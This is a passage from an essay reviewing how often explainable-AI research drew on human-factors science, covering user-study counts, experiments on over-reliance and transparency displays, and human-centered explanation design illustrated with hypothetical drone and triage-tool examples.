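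To check the model, Moshkovitz and colleagues answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with it on 88%. The sample drew on 20 different questions, so probably only one or two of the 25 were about user studies. Mistakes matter more when the thing counted is rare. If the model wrongly identified a user study in 5% of the papers that had none, those errors would make up more than 40% of its count.

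| Count | Papers | How they were scored | Tested on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 14 from a 2017 reading list | The researchers read them | 4 (29%) |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced a method, 2014–2020 | The researchers read them | About 20% |
| *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* | 18,254 found by keyword | A second keyword search, then three readers | 128 (0.7%) |
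| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from three conferences, 2023–2025 | A language model answered set questions | 11% |

The best estimate is that between a tenth and a fifth of explainable AI papers at leading computer-science conferences included human research. Counting human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common, would raise the estimate. The figures of 20% for 2014–2020 and 11% for 2023–2025 do not establish a decline, because Nauta and colleagues, who produced the earlier figure, reviewed papers by hand, covered more conferences, and included only papers with new methods.

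*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) repeats an earlier count in which only 5% of 381 papers explicitly focused on deeper evaluation. This is the share of papers mainly about evaluation, not the share that drew on human research, so it might leave out a paper that introduced a new method and tested it thoroughly with doctors.

### Who the people were

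These percentages don't measure the quality of the tests, which Suh and her colleagues examined more closely in their 128 papers. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and many gave no information about participants' expertise or their relationship to the researchers. Many used college students even where the intended users were doctors or pilots, and some had only two or three experts. Some tests asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, yes or no. Others compared the method with an obviously worse explanation, such as one with grammatical errors. Under the rule, all of these count as validation, as would an experiment in which trained operators had to catch a machine's mistakes.

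Testing on people does not imply much use of psychology either. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) describes an earlier review of user studies that identified the integration of psychological science as a particular need for future research. And citing Miller and colleagues did not make testing much more likely. Only 11 of the 253 papers that passed the second search cited them. Six of those 11 had tested their method on people and five had not, about the same proportion as in the rest. (The numbers are tiny, and all 253 papers had already mentioned human testing of some kind in their abstracts.)

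People who use explanation methods in their own projects seem to test at a similar rate. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. Half said their explanations were meant partly for experts outside machine learning, and about three in ten named non-experts. Only four had used a user study to check whether the explanations were correct, though the question might have missed people who tested only whether an explanation was useful. Most respondents were academics, and 62% named machine-learning researchers and practitioners as an audience, so for many of them the real users included colleagues.

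### The missing count

Testing with people is the best measured of the three practices, though the estimates disagree. Researchers have measured citation of the psychology of explanation only roughly, with a scan of 17 papers and a database whose labels mix up the fields. Nobody appears to have published a count for human-factors science, so the evidence is limited to one title in tenth place, one cluster called "Trust", and the impressions of critics who know the literature well.

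A researcher could do the count using *XAI Scholar*, Jacovi's published list of papers, which comes with code that retrieves each paper's references from Semantic Scholar. She would first need a list of human-factors works compiled without relying on subject labels. It could include everything in journals such as *Human Factors* and *Ergonomics*, plus standard works on supervisory control, situation awareness and trust in automation published elsewhere. She would also need a list for the psychology of explanation. A program could then count, for each year, the papers that cite at least one work on either list. *XAI Scholar* ends in 2022, so she would have to extend it, and it leans toward computer science and well-known papers.

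A citation alone shows little about influence, so she would also have to read the papers. She might take a random sample of 400 papers that introduce a method and record whether each citation of human research shaped the explanation, supplied a way to measure its effect, or only supported a sentence in the introduction. If 5% of all such papers had these citations, the share in her sample would usually be within about two percentage points of that. For every paper with a user test, she would note who the participants were, whether they had a decision to make, and whether the model was sometimes wrong. A second reader should score the same papers independently, because deciding whether a citation shaped a design takes judgment. She would still miss some influence, such as a rating scale that researchers copied from an intermediate paper without citing the psychologists who wrote it.

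She would also need a comparison to tell whether a rate of 5% is low, because engineers who build robots or driver-assistance systems might cite human factors just as rarely. Grote believed that the field has had less influence on AI than on other kinds of automation, and doing the same count for papers about those machines would test her claim.

Comparing the human-factors work that papers cite with the tests they report would help explain why the two fields developed apart. If the main obstacle was the cost of experiments, many papers that report no study with operators should still use human-factors work to limit their claims or choose their measures. If most researchers never came across that work, papers without such a study should hardly mention it, and even those that tested their methods on people should mostly measure whether participants liked the explanation.

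## Whether human-factors knowledge would have improved the explanations

If the critics are right that explainable-AI researchers rarely drew on human-factors science, this mattered only if that knowledge would have led them to better explanations, or shown them sooner that theirs did not work well. Almost any old field can look prophetic in hindsight, because someone in it will have warned about nearly everything. A fairer test is to compare what human-factors researchers had written by 2016 with what experiments on AI explanations found later.

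Chen and colleagues' 2014 report for the US Army Research Laboratory is useful here because it summarized what human-factors specialists then believed about showing operators a machine's reasoning. They thought that operators tend to over-rely on automation, that extra information on a display takes effort to process, and that what operators need to see depends on how much time they have.

### Over-reliance

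The first expectation came from the 1997 article by Parasuraman and Riley that later made Jacovi's list of most-cited psychology works. An operator who trusts a machine too much stops monitoring it properly. She then misses problems when the machine raises no alert, or follows the machine despite signs that it is wrong. There was also some direct evidence about explanations. *Human-AI Teaming*, a National Academies report, cites a 2015 paper by Adrian Bussone and others for the risk that explanations lead people to rely too much on a system.

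Many machine-learning researchers found early user studies encouraging. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed studies in which explanations had improved people's accuracy and found that the AI alone would have done better in every one. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

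An explanation can look useful in such a study just by making people accept the AI's answer more often. If people alone are right half the time and the AI is right 90% of the time, an explanation that persuades them to take the AI's answer in an additional 10% of cases raises their accuracy by 4 points, a tenth of the 40-point gap, even if it doesn't help them tell when the AI is right. If people and the AI are equally accurate, the same persuasion doesn't improve accuracy.

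Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge beer reviews, judge book reviews, or answer logic questions from the American law-school admission test, with about 100 workers in each condition. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, and workers earned bonuses that they could not get by copying it. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, this usually meant highlighting the words that had most influenced the answer, which the researchers found with LIME. (Marco Ribeiro, who had led the work on LIME, was one of the co-authors.)

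On beer reviews, people alone got 82% right, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence got 89%, and people who also saw highlighted words got 88%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. Highlighting evidence for both possible answers, doing so only when the AI was unsure, and replacing the computed highlights with ones chosen by a person did no better than showing the confidence score alone. Explaining the AI's answer usually made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects roughly canceled. On book reviews, however, people who saw explanations did about 5% better on the AI's mistakes, perhaps because those mistakes were easy to see.

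Many participants still liked the explanations. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the hand-picked highlights said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

Experts also over-relied on interpretability tools. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists explore a model that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six used a model built to be readable and five used SHAP. The researchers had planted faults of the kind data scientists meet at work, and asked questions that should have led participants to notice them.

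| Problem | How the researchers set it up | Participants who identified it |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled gaps | Set the age of 10% of high earners to 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different labels | 1 of 11 |
| The same information twice | Recorded education in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Grouped working hours into blocks of 30 | 3 of 11 |
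| Outdated data | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work now | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples | Asked how to improve the model, given 20 of its errors | 8 of 11 |

Participants did not need the tool to find the problem that nearly all of them identified. Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, who tended to favor deploying the model even when they had noticed something suspicious or had been shown nonsensical explanations, though more experienced people did this less. Some trusted the tools because they were publicly available and produced charts. This is much like an operator trusting an instrument because it is on the panel, and it would not have surprised Parasuraman and Riley.

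The newest experiments use explanations written in fluent prose by language models. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), persuasive explanations did not improve people's accuracy. They raised reliance on the AI's wrong predictions at least as much as on its right ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a slightly better result. Explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, while the rate at which they corrected wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a drop that could easily be chance. Explanations helped a little overall, but the paper warns against concluding that they helped people tell good advice from bad.

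The most favorable recent evidence comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find and analyze experiments on people working with generative AI. The agents extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People did better with the AI than alone, by about half a standard deviation. But in experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with the AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by about a third of a standard deviation.

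Vaccaro and colleagues found that working with AI improved people's performance more in experiments where the AI explained itself (p = 0.002). They call this analysis exploratory, and because it compares different experiments, the ones with explanations may have differed in other ways. The gains were also larger where the AI was stronger than the person, a situation in which people can improve simply by following the AI. The researchers did not report that explanations helped the person and AI together outperform the better of the two alone.

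Human-factors researchers were right about over-reliance, and their knowledge would have helped most with measurement. Chen and colleagues' 2014 classification separated accepting bad advice from accepting good advice. A researcher who had used it would have seen early on that explanations increased both.

### Attention

The second expectation was that operators would have to work harder as a display showed them more. Chen and colleagues thought designers could offset some of this extra work by having the display do calculations for the operator and combine the information into simple graphics.

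*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) found what looks like harm from too much information in the simplest kind of readable model. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model multiplied each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and added up the results. Some participants saw these numbers and others saw only the prediction. Separately, some had a model with two features and others one with eight. The predictions on the test apartments were identical after rounding, so only the presentation differed.

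People who could see how the two-feature model worked were the best at guessing its predictions. But they did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have helped them. The last two apartments were unusual because they had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see how the model worked were less likely to correct these mistakes than people who could not.

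The researchers had declined to predict the direction of this last result, reasoning that people who understand a model better might be better able to correct it, or might follow it more. Chen and colleagues had been less cautious, writing that rates of misuse "should be much lower if the interface is transparent". The experiment does not refute them, because by transparency they meant a display of the machine's goals, reasons and expected results, and a list of multipliers is a poor version of that. Still, a machine-learning researcher who had relied on this part of the human-factors literature in 2016 could have become more confident that showing the model's workings would help people catch its errors.

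In the experiments with language models, persuasive explanations made people's response times longer and more variable without improving their decisions. DARPA's program had also found that interpreting explanations took effort that could lower performance.

### Timing

The third expectation was that an operator in a hurry might need less explanation. Chen and colleagues suggested that she could decide well enough from the machine's proposed action and projected outcome, without seeing its reasoning.

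Two of the apartment experiments give evidence on whether the timing of information matters. In the third, people made their own estimate before they saw the model. Those who then saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than people shown the workings in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had already noticed the extra bathroom. This comparison is only suggestive because it is between separate experiments. The fourth gives better evidence because the researchers randomly chose which participants saw a line of text pointing out that an apartment was unusual. For those who saw it, the harm from seeing the model's workings nearly disappeared. The line was an alert, one of the oldest devices in human factors, and it directed attention to the apartment, which the model's workings had not done.

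In her 2019 slides, Mica Endsley made timing central to the contrast between explainability and transparency. She wrote that explainability is often retrospective, focuses on why the system acted as it did, and is separate from the system's actions. Transparency is in real time and built into the operator's display. It also covers more, because the operator has to know what the machine is doing, whether it can handle the conditions ahead, and whether to step in. Endsley wanted this information to be persistent so that operators could keep correcting their understanding of a learning system as it changed.

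Her contrast is too sharp in one respect. LIME can explain a prediction before anybody acts on it, and the highlighted reviews in Bansal and colleagues' experiment appeared on the same screen as the decision. These explanations came in time but did not help. They lacked the other content Endsley describes, such as whether the AI often got that kind of review wrong.

Human-factors researchers also disagreed about when explanations should be given. According to the National Academies committee, some expect learning systems to need more real-time display, because operators' mental models will be out of date. Others think people in demanding military settings will be too busy to evaluate a machine as it works, so its reasoning should be explained in training and briefings beforehand or in debriefings afterward. The committee cites a 2021 paper by Christopher Miller (not the Miller of the "inmates"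 argument) for the second view. DARPA's decision to explain a drone's actions after the mission is consistent with that view.

### Three levels on one flight

Chen's framework shows what information a human-factors designer would have given the operator whose supply drone turned west around the ridge. The figures in this example are invented.

| Level | What the display shows | What a designer would need from a learned drone |
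|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals, current state and proposed actions | "Delivering to unit B. Passing west of the ridge, then north." | A route, which the network may not have |
| 2. Reasoning and constraints | "Wind over the pass is above the safe limit. Must keep 15% battery." | A true account of what influenced the turn |
| 3. Projected outcome and uncertainty | "Arrival 12 minutes late with 19% battery. Chance of success 85%." | A simulation of the rest of the flight, and honest probabilities |

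A designer would show some of this graphically instead of in sentences. She might draw the planned route on the map, and Chen and colleagues show an idea from other researchers in which the size and opacity of a vehicle's icon convey its time to target and its capabilities. An operator with ten seconds to decide could look at the first and third levels and skip the second. The levels are separate kinds of information, so the others remain useful when one is left out.

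If engineers had written the drone's planning software, the program would already contain each of these lines. For a network, the last column is the hard one to fill in. A network that has learned to output "turn west" from the current camera image may only respond to each image, without planning a route. To show a route, somebody would have to run the network forward in a simulator, and the route's accuracy would depend on how closely the simulated wind matched the real wind.

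### The record of transparency displays

Neglecting human-factors displays would have mattered little if they had worked no better than heat maps. The best-known result in their favor is an experiment by Mercado and colleagues. In each mission, a software agent offered the operator a top plan and a second-best plan, and each participant worked with all three levels of display detail. As the display showed more, participants made better use of the agent and reported more trust in it, but no more workload.

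Most of the improvement came from rejecting bad advice, which is nearly the opposite of what Bansal and colleagues found. The task may explain part of the difference, since participants who doubted the agent's first plan had a second one ready, while people who doubted a highlighted review had to work out the answer alone. The reasoning on the display also described constraints on the mission, which operators can compare with what they know, whereas highlighted words mostly repeat the AI's case.

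*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) similarly reports two studies in which displays based on Chen's model improved performance without necessarily adding to workload. Trust stopped rising once the display included uncertainty, as one would hope. The National Academies committee also relies on a review in which Christopher Wickens and others found significant support, across 15 studies, for transparency as a remedy for operators losing track of what automation is doing.

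The evidence is weaker than it sounds. Much of it comes from people who developed these ideas, since Endsley chaired the committee and Chen's group ran several of the experiments it cites. The committee found that the studies displayed widely varying kinds of information, and it could not say which kind was most valuable. Chen and colleagues had expected workload to increase, but most of the human-factors experiments the committee lists found no increase. One that showed drivers a car's uncertainty found that workload rose, even though the drivers became better at taking over control.

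The hardest test of transparency is with professional operators in realistic conditions. Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson studied licensed operators in a nuclear power plant simulator and reported in *Human Factors* in 2021 that transparency helped in some arrangements but not in others. The gains students show in simulated missions may therefore shrink when operators already know the plant well, though there is too little evidence to say how often.

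Critics within human factors thought the field had studied AI too narrowly. Mueller and colleagues wrote in 2019 that its research on AI usually took one of only a few perspectives, among them transparency and "monolithic trust states". At the National Academies panel, Hoffman objected to calibrated trust, a popular idea in the field, because it suggests that trust is a single quantity that should settle at the right point on a scale. He thought a person always has a changing mixture of justified and unjustified trust and mistrust in a machine's various functions. The drone's operator might rightly trust its steering and wrongly trust its battery estimate, and a questionnaire that averages the two would not show the danger. This objection applies to experiments that report a rise in trust, whether they come from an Army laboratory or a machine-learning conference.

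### Two readings of the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor reading indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the nose and the oncoming air, and an alert labeled "AOA Disagree" should have appeared when their readings differed, but it did not work on most of the fleet.

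Endsley and Clancey both used the case at the 2019 panel. Endsley put the names of the software and the alert on a slide headed "Example of Transparency". She did not write out her argument, but her definitions suggest that the pilots needed to see that an automatic system was moving the nose, and that it was acting on a reading the other sensor contradicted.

Clancey said that adding an explanation module "would not have prevented the planes from crashing". He blamed the methods that manufacturers and the Federal Aviation Administration used for design, certification and training, which he considered inadequate for modern automation. Adding a new automatic function to an existing aircraft can produce unforeseen interactions with the crew. He also criticized human factors for concentrating on failures during operations, when he thought the most important ones were now happening during research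 and development. He proposed simulating the whole work system, including the people, before building the machine. At NASA he had helped simulate how an aircraft's collision-avoidance system interacts with pilots who are talking to air-traffic controllers, the combination that led to the fatal collision over Überlingen.

These readings are compatible. A working alert would have given the pilots a clue, but they could hardly have interpreted it without training that told them MCAS existed. Clancey's account also explains why the alert was missing, which Endsley's does not. But adding a display is much cheaper than changing how aircraft are certified, and a crew with a minute to act would want the display.

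The crashes are weaker evidence about learned models than either speaker's use of them suggests. Engineers wrote MCAS, and anyone with its specification could explain in a sentence, without LIME or SHAP, why it pushed the nose down. The case is strong evidence that people need to see what automation is doing, but it doesn't settle what to show them when even the engineers don't know why the system acted.

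### What carries over to learned models

Human-factors knowledge about people carries over best to explainable AI. Online workers, data scientists and users of language models over-relied on AI systems, as operators had on older machines, so neural networks do not seem to prevent over-reliance.

Human-factors advice about what to display carries over only in part. Chen's second level, the system's reasoning, is hard to display because an explanation may not be faithful to how the model reached its answer. The third level, uncertainty, is easier. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the AI made eight mistakes in each set of 50 reviews, and a person who double-checked only the 25 reviews on which it was less confident would have looked at seven of the eight mistakes. But the network's raw confidence scores were unreliable, as they often are with neural networks, and the researchers had to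 correct them statistically before showing them to anyone. A human-factors specialist would have known to ask for confidence scores but would have needed a machine-learning colleague to make them reliable.

Even a corrected score doesn't help with the eighth mistake, which the AI makes with confidence. The National Academies committee identified an open problem: how to show people that a system is near its limits when the system cannot recognize those limits itself. Showing the operator more information about the world and less about the model might help. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, people who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to trust the AI less, while people who used its explanations tended to trust it more. These are only correlations, and people who already distrusted the AI may have gone looking for evidence. But the same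 idea underlies Emilie Roth's example of opaque planning tools.

In *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, Auste Simkute (2024) concluded that explanation techniques had not been effective in practice for experts such as doctors and social workers, and could make over-reliance worse. Drawing on human-factors research, she proposed that designers match the form of an explanation to the user's expertise, the risk and the time available. Her framework is conceptual, and she developed its examples in workshops with interface designers, so it still needs testing on people making real decisions.

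By 2016, human-factors knowledge could have given explanation researchers a better way to score their experiments, a plain statement of uncertainty as a strong baseline to test explanations against, and a reason to worry about users' attention. They could not have learned from it how to make a good explanation of a neural network. The delay was also fairly short, since Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported the main warning in 2018, two years after LIME, building on psychologists' research on how people take advice from algorithms. Many researchers kept producing heat maps afterward, so earlier warnings might have changed less than the critics hope.

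### A direct comparison

It is hard to tell whether human-factors knowledge would have produced better explanations, and not just better criticism of them, because the experiments each tested one approach on its own task. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers autonomous ships supervised from shore. It finds that operators' unsafe actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies, and proposes combining explanations with real-time monitoring of the operator's state. The proposal assumes that the benefits of the two approaches add up. The apartment experiments are a reason to doubt this, since more information can make people worse at noticing what matters.

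A suitable experiment would cross a display built on Chen's levels with feature attributions. All the operators would supervise the same drone, flown by the same learned network, and see its position and a corrected confidence score. Half would also have the display, which would show the projected route, constraints and outcome. Half of those with the display and half of those without it would also get a feature attribution for every change of course. All four conditions need the confidence score, because otherwise any benefit of the display could come from the score alone.

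The operators would decide during the flight whether to take over, and the next day which missions to give the drone. The National Academies committee's view implies that the display should help mainly with the first decision and the attributions mainly with the second. Pauses during a flight would ruin the test, but the second decision is unhurried, so researchers could reveal the information for it in stages. The operator would choose before seeing the drone's record, again after seeing it, and again after seeing the attributions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reveals information in stages to separate the effect of an AI's prediction from that of its explanation.

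The drone must make some bad turns with high confidence, or operators could identify the bad turns from the confidence score alone. Suppose operators allow 60% of bad turns without the display and 45% with it. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 170 bad turns in each condition. If one flight in five contains a bad turn, the experiment needs 1,700 flights, or about 280 hours at ten minutes each. Oregon State's first experiment used almost that many hours. The real figure would be higher, because one operator's decisions resemble each other and because operators need training first.

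Online workers would be cheaper, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that these workers tended to benefit less from AI than other participants, and they have no supervisory habits for the display to support. Ten-minute flights also leave out the long, quiet shifts that Bainbridge worried about. A smaller group of trained operators would have to fly the same comparison over several weeks to show whether either approach still helps once the drone has been right for days.

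## Whether human-centered explainable AI has reconnected the fields

Since about 2020, a growing group of researchers has worked under the name human-centered explainable AI. They start with the people who need an explanation and the setting those people work in, then choose or invent an algorithm. If they draw on human-factors science, the two fields have begun to reconnect. But researchers can care about users and still take their ideas from elsewhere, as people in human-computer interaction (HCI) did after they left human factors in the 1980s.

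### The people around the system

Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl, computer scientists at Georgia Tech, argued in 2020 for a "reflective sociotechnical approach." "Sociotechnical" means that designers consider the machine together with the organization that uses it, and "reflective" means that they keep asking what their usual way of working leads them to overlook. Ehsan took the idea of reflection from Phil Agre, an AI researcher who wanted his colleagues to criticize their own methods while continuing to build things.

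Ehsan described how he gradually came to this view in The Gradient's *Towards Human-Centered Explainable AI*. He and his colleagues first trained a neural network on people's explanations so that it could give reasons in plain English for a software agent's actions. They checked its sentences with a computed score, and only later asked people whether the reasons were plausible. Then a technology company hired him because nobody was using its product.

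The company had built an AI system to help security analysts manage firewalls, where ports that people open and forget to close leave gaps for attackers. The system was accurate and explained its recommendations, yet the analysts ignored it. The team's director assumed that they needed better explanations. After interviewing, surveying and observing the staff, Ehsan concluded that the problem was responsibility. The analyst, not the AI, would suffer for following a bad recommendation, and she had no legitimate way to contest one, so ignoring the system was the safest choice. The analysts wanted to see which colleagues had received similar recommendations, what they had done, when and why. Ehsan calls this social transparency, and he reports that use of the system rose steeply after the team added a version of it.

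Ehsan gives no figures, and more use does not necessarily mean better use. An analyst who sees that three colleagues accepted similar advice may accept hers without checking, and if the first colleague was wrong, the display will have spread the mistake. Ehsan's diagnosis is more convincing than his measure of success. It resembles Woods's 1985 warning about users who are responsible for a machine's decisions but cannot safely override it. Ehsan reached the same point through fieldwork and grounds his approach in HCI and critical studies of AI. Woods's work would have directed him to the problem, but not to the solution of showing analysts their colleagues' decisions.

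### Designing from questions

Vera Liao, who worked with Ehsan on social transparency, had already helped develop a method that an ordinary product team can follow. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2022) describes it. Liao's group interviewed 20 designers and collected the questions that users commonly ask about 16 machine-learning applications, producing a bank of more than 50 questions in nine categories. Six categories cover how the model behaves: how it works in general, why it gave this output, why it did not give another, what would change the output, what would leave it the same, and what would happen if some input were different. The other three cover the model's performance, its training data, and what its output is for.

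A team first finds out which of these questions its own users ask, then consults a table that matches each category of question to techniques. For example, LIME and SHAP suit "why this output?", while counterfactual methods, which look for the smallest change that would alter the output, suit "what would have to be different?" Designers and data scientists choose techniques together, then build, test and revise a design.

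This makes the advice to "consider the user" specific enough to act on. It also covers information unrelated to a model's internals, such as the uncertainty of each prediction. Liao and Varshney cite two studies in which showing that uncertainty did more to help people rely on the model appropriately than explaining the prediction did. But the questions came from designers' reports of what users ask, and the table concentrates on techniques available in open-source toolkits. A team that follows it closely will probably build some kind of explanation, even if its users need an alarm.

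### One triage tool, three designs

In a hypothetical crowded emergency department, a triage nurse decides the order in which patients see a doctor. When each patient arrives, a model estimates the chance that they will need intensive care within a day, and it flags anyone above 20%. A 71-year-old man comes in feeling weak, and the model estimates his chance at 16%, so it does not flag him.

Suppose the designers begin with an algorithm they already have, SHAP, and put a bar chart next to every score. The man's chart starts from the average patient's 10%, adds 8 points for his age, 5 for a slight fever and 4 for low blood pressure, and subtracts 11 for his normal pulse. The chart is faithful to the model, and the designers can prove this without leaving their desks. But the man takes beta-blockers, which slow the heart, so his pulse could look normal even if he had a serious infection. The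 model has no data on his medicines. Without the 11-point deduction, his score would have been 27% and the tool would have flagged him. A nurse who knew about the drug and had time to study the chart might catch this, but one with fourteen people waiting is more likely to see a normal pulse that seems to support the low score.

Designers who begin with users' questions would interview the nurses first and sort what they hear.

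| What nurses ask | Category | What the tool could show |
|---|---|---|
| Why is he below the woman with chest pain? | Why not another output | The differences that put her first |
| Would it flag him if his blood pressure fell? | What if | His score at a lower pressure |
| How far can I trust a 16%? | Performance | Of 100 patients who scored 16%, about 16 needed intensive care |
| Does it know what drugs he takes? | Data | A list of the model's inputs, which leaves out medicines |

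The last two rows are an improvement because a nurse would learn from them that an unflagged patient can still be at considerable risk, and that the model's inputs leave out the fact that matters most about this man. Liao and Varshney, discussing a similar tool, point out that a doctor wants an overview while learning the system and the reasons for a particular score while treating a patient. So the list of inputs belongs partly in the nurses' training. They also cite evidence that people short of time process explanations less well, which is a reason to keep most of the detail hidden until a nurse asks for it.

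A method that collects users' questions will tend to miss the problems that users don't notice. A normal pulse and a low score won't prompt a nurse to ask about medicines, and people who trust a machine too much don't question it. Human-factors researchers have studied these problems since the experiments on attention around 1950.

Designers who begin with the work would watch several night shifts before designing anything. They might find that the model scores each patient only once, on arrival, though some wait five hours and get worse. They might also find that nurses share their doubts about particular patients only in conversation, so a warning about beta-blockers is lost if somebody forgets to mention it at the change of shift. Their tool would show every waiting patient on one screen, with the age of each measurement, and prompt the nurse to take a new one when a score was out of date.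 It would warn her when a patient was taking a drug that makes his pulse misleading. It would also keep the previous nurse's notes, such as "Moved up at 2:10, on beta-blockers."

The note applies Ehsan's idea of social transparency. The rest of the design is mostly supervisory control, since the nurse monitors an automatic ranking and has to notice when to step in. These designers would still want SHAP, because a developer who saw the model subtract 11 points for a normal pulse in hundreds of elderly patients might ask a doctor whether that made sense. They would also need permission to observe an emergency department at night, and several more months.

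### The CHI workshops

Ehsan, Riedl, Liao and others have built a community around the approach, mainly through a workshop first held in 2021 at CHI, the main HCI conference. The first two workshops together attracted more than 220 participants from over 18 countries and more than 110 submissions. Tim Miller spoke at the first, which was about getting beyond algorithms. Tania Lombrozo, whose experiments on simple explanations Miller had used in his "inmates" argument, spoke at the second. By then participants were discussing how companies could use explanations to manipulate people, for instance to make them adopt a system they ought to doubt. In 2023 the organizers wanted remedies, including designs that resist such misuse and ways to hold companies to account for explanations they give only to look ethical.

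In 2024 the organizers built the workshop around large language models, and the 2025 program included hallucinated explanations and tests of language models. This suited people who had always said that explanation involves more than showing a model's inner workings. A company that rents a language model from another company usually cannot inspect those workings, but it can still tell users what the model is bad at, which documents an answer came from, and what their colleagues did with similar answers.

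The workshop shares with human factors an important interest in trust and reliance. The organizers have asked how to keep explanations from encouraging over-reliance, and when people should trust an explanation or ignore it. They have also asked whether a self-driving car needs a different kind of explanation from a program that approves loans. But in 2023 they sought participants from explainable AI, HCI, psychology, machine learning and the social sciences, and did not list human factors, even though the term appears in the conference's subtitle.

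### Scales and a scorecard

Human-factors specialists have also worked to connect the two fields, and their most widely usable contribution is a set of measures. Hoffman's group, which had worked in the DARPA program, published it in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023). It includes a seven-item checklist on which independent researchers judge an explanation, and a matching scale on which users rate their satisfaction. The two are separate because an explanation that looks good to an expert may not satisfy the person using it. Another checklist asks people why they wanted an explanation, with answers such as "I was surprised by the AI's actions and want to know what I missed." The set also includes an eight-item trust scale and a guide to methods for finding out how a user thinks the system works.

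These questionnaires bring older research on automation into explainable AI, often without anyone noticing. The satisfaction scale draws on Bonnie Muir's studies of trust in machines from the 1980s and 1990s. Most items in the trust scale come from a questionnaire that Béatrice Cahour and Jean-François Forzy gave to drivers in a study of cruise control.

The trust scale measures how much people trust a system but not whether they are right to, and that would matter in the hospital. One item reads, "I can count on it to be correct all the time," and no nurse should agree with that about the triage tool. Another is about being wary of the tool, as she should be with patients who take beta-blockers. A nurse who knew precisely when to trust the tool would therefore get a middling score, and so would a nurse who had no idea and felt lukewarm. Hoffman's group knows this. They write that no existing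 trust scale, including theirs, treats trust as something that changes over time, and they want researchers to repeat the questions during an experiment and combine them with measures of understanding and performance. They had tested the measures only in small studies of their own, though some DARPA teams and some outside researchers had adopted them.

Their advice on mental models is practical because researchers need to interview only ten or twelve participants to see whether those who understand the system best also perform best. If they do, later studies can measure performance alone. This partly answers the complaint that human-factors methods are too slow for AI projects.

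The same group also produced the Self-Explanation Scorecard (Mueller et al., 2021), which ranks the material a system gives people who are trying to understand it on their own. The examples in the right-hand column apply the scorecard to the triage tool.

| Level | What the system offers | In the triage tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | A bare 16% |
| 2 | Features | The SHAP bars |
| 3 | Successes | Patients it flagged correctly |
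| 4 | Mechanisms | A general description of how it works |
| 5 | The AI's reasoning | The rules or weights behind a score |
| 6 | Failures | Patients it missed |
| 7 | Comparisons | This man beside the woman with chest pain |
| 8 | Diagnoses of failures | "It misses patients whose drugs slow the pulse" |

The levels are ordered by the complexity of the reasoning they support, and Mueller and colleagues do not claim that a higher level will always work better. Still, the scale is a useful corrective for a field that has put so much effort into feature attributions, which are at the second of its eight levels. The sentence at the eighth level would help the nurse more than bar charts would, and it would be easy to display once somebody had found the pattern.

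The scorecard covers only what a system shows, not when the user sees it, how long she has to read it or what else she is watching. Gary Klein and others first wrote the scorecard for DARPA's program, and like that program, it suits someone studying a system better than someone supervising one.

### Situation awareness and teaming

Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah, who work on robotics at MIT, made the most direct attempt to bring supervision into explainable AI. In 2020, and more fully in 2022, they proposed sorting explanations by Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. An explanation can help a person perceive what an AI system has done, comprehend why it did so, or project what it will do next or in other circumstances. Chen had used the same levels in a model for designing displays for software agents. Sanneman and Shah used them to decide which explanations an AI system needs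 and how to test those explanations.

They begin with what a person has to know to do her job, and only then turn to techniques. For the nurse, perception would include which patients the tool has scored and how old the readings are. Comprehension would include why the man's score is 16% and what the model leaves out, and projection would include how far his score would rise if his blood pressure fell. They also borrow Endsley's way of testing. Researchers run a simulated shift, stop it without warning, blank the screens, and ask the nurse which patient is in most danger and what the tool will do when the next reading comes in. Her answers show what she has taken in, which a satisfaction questionnaire does not measure. The method works only where someone can simulate the job, and a high score shows that she was well informed but not that she would have acted well.

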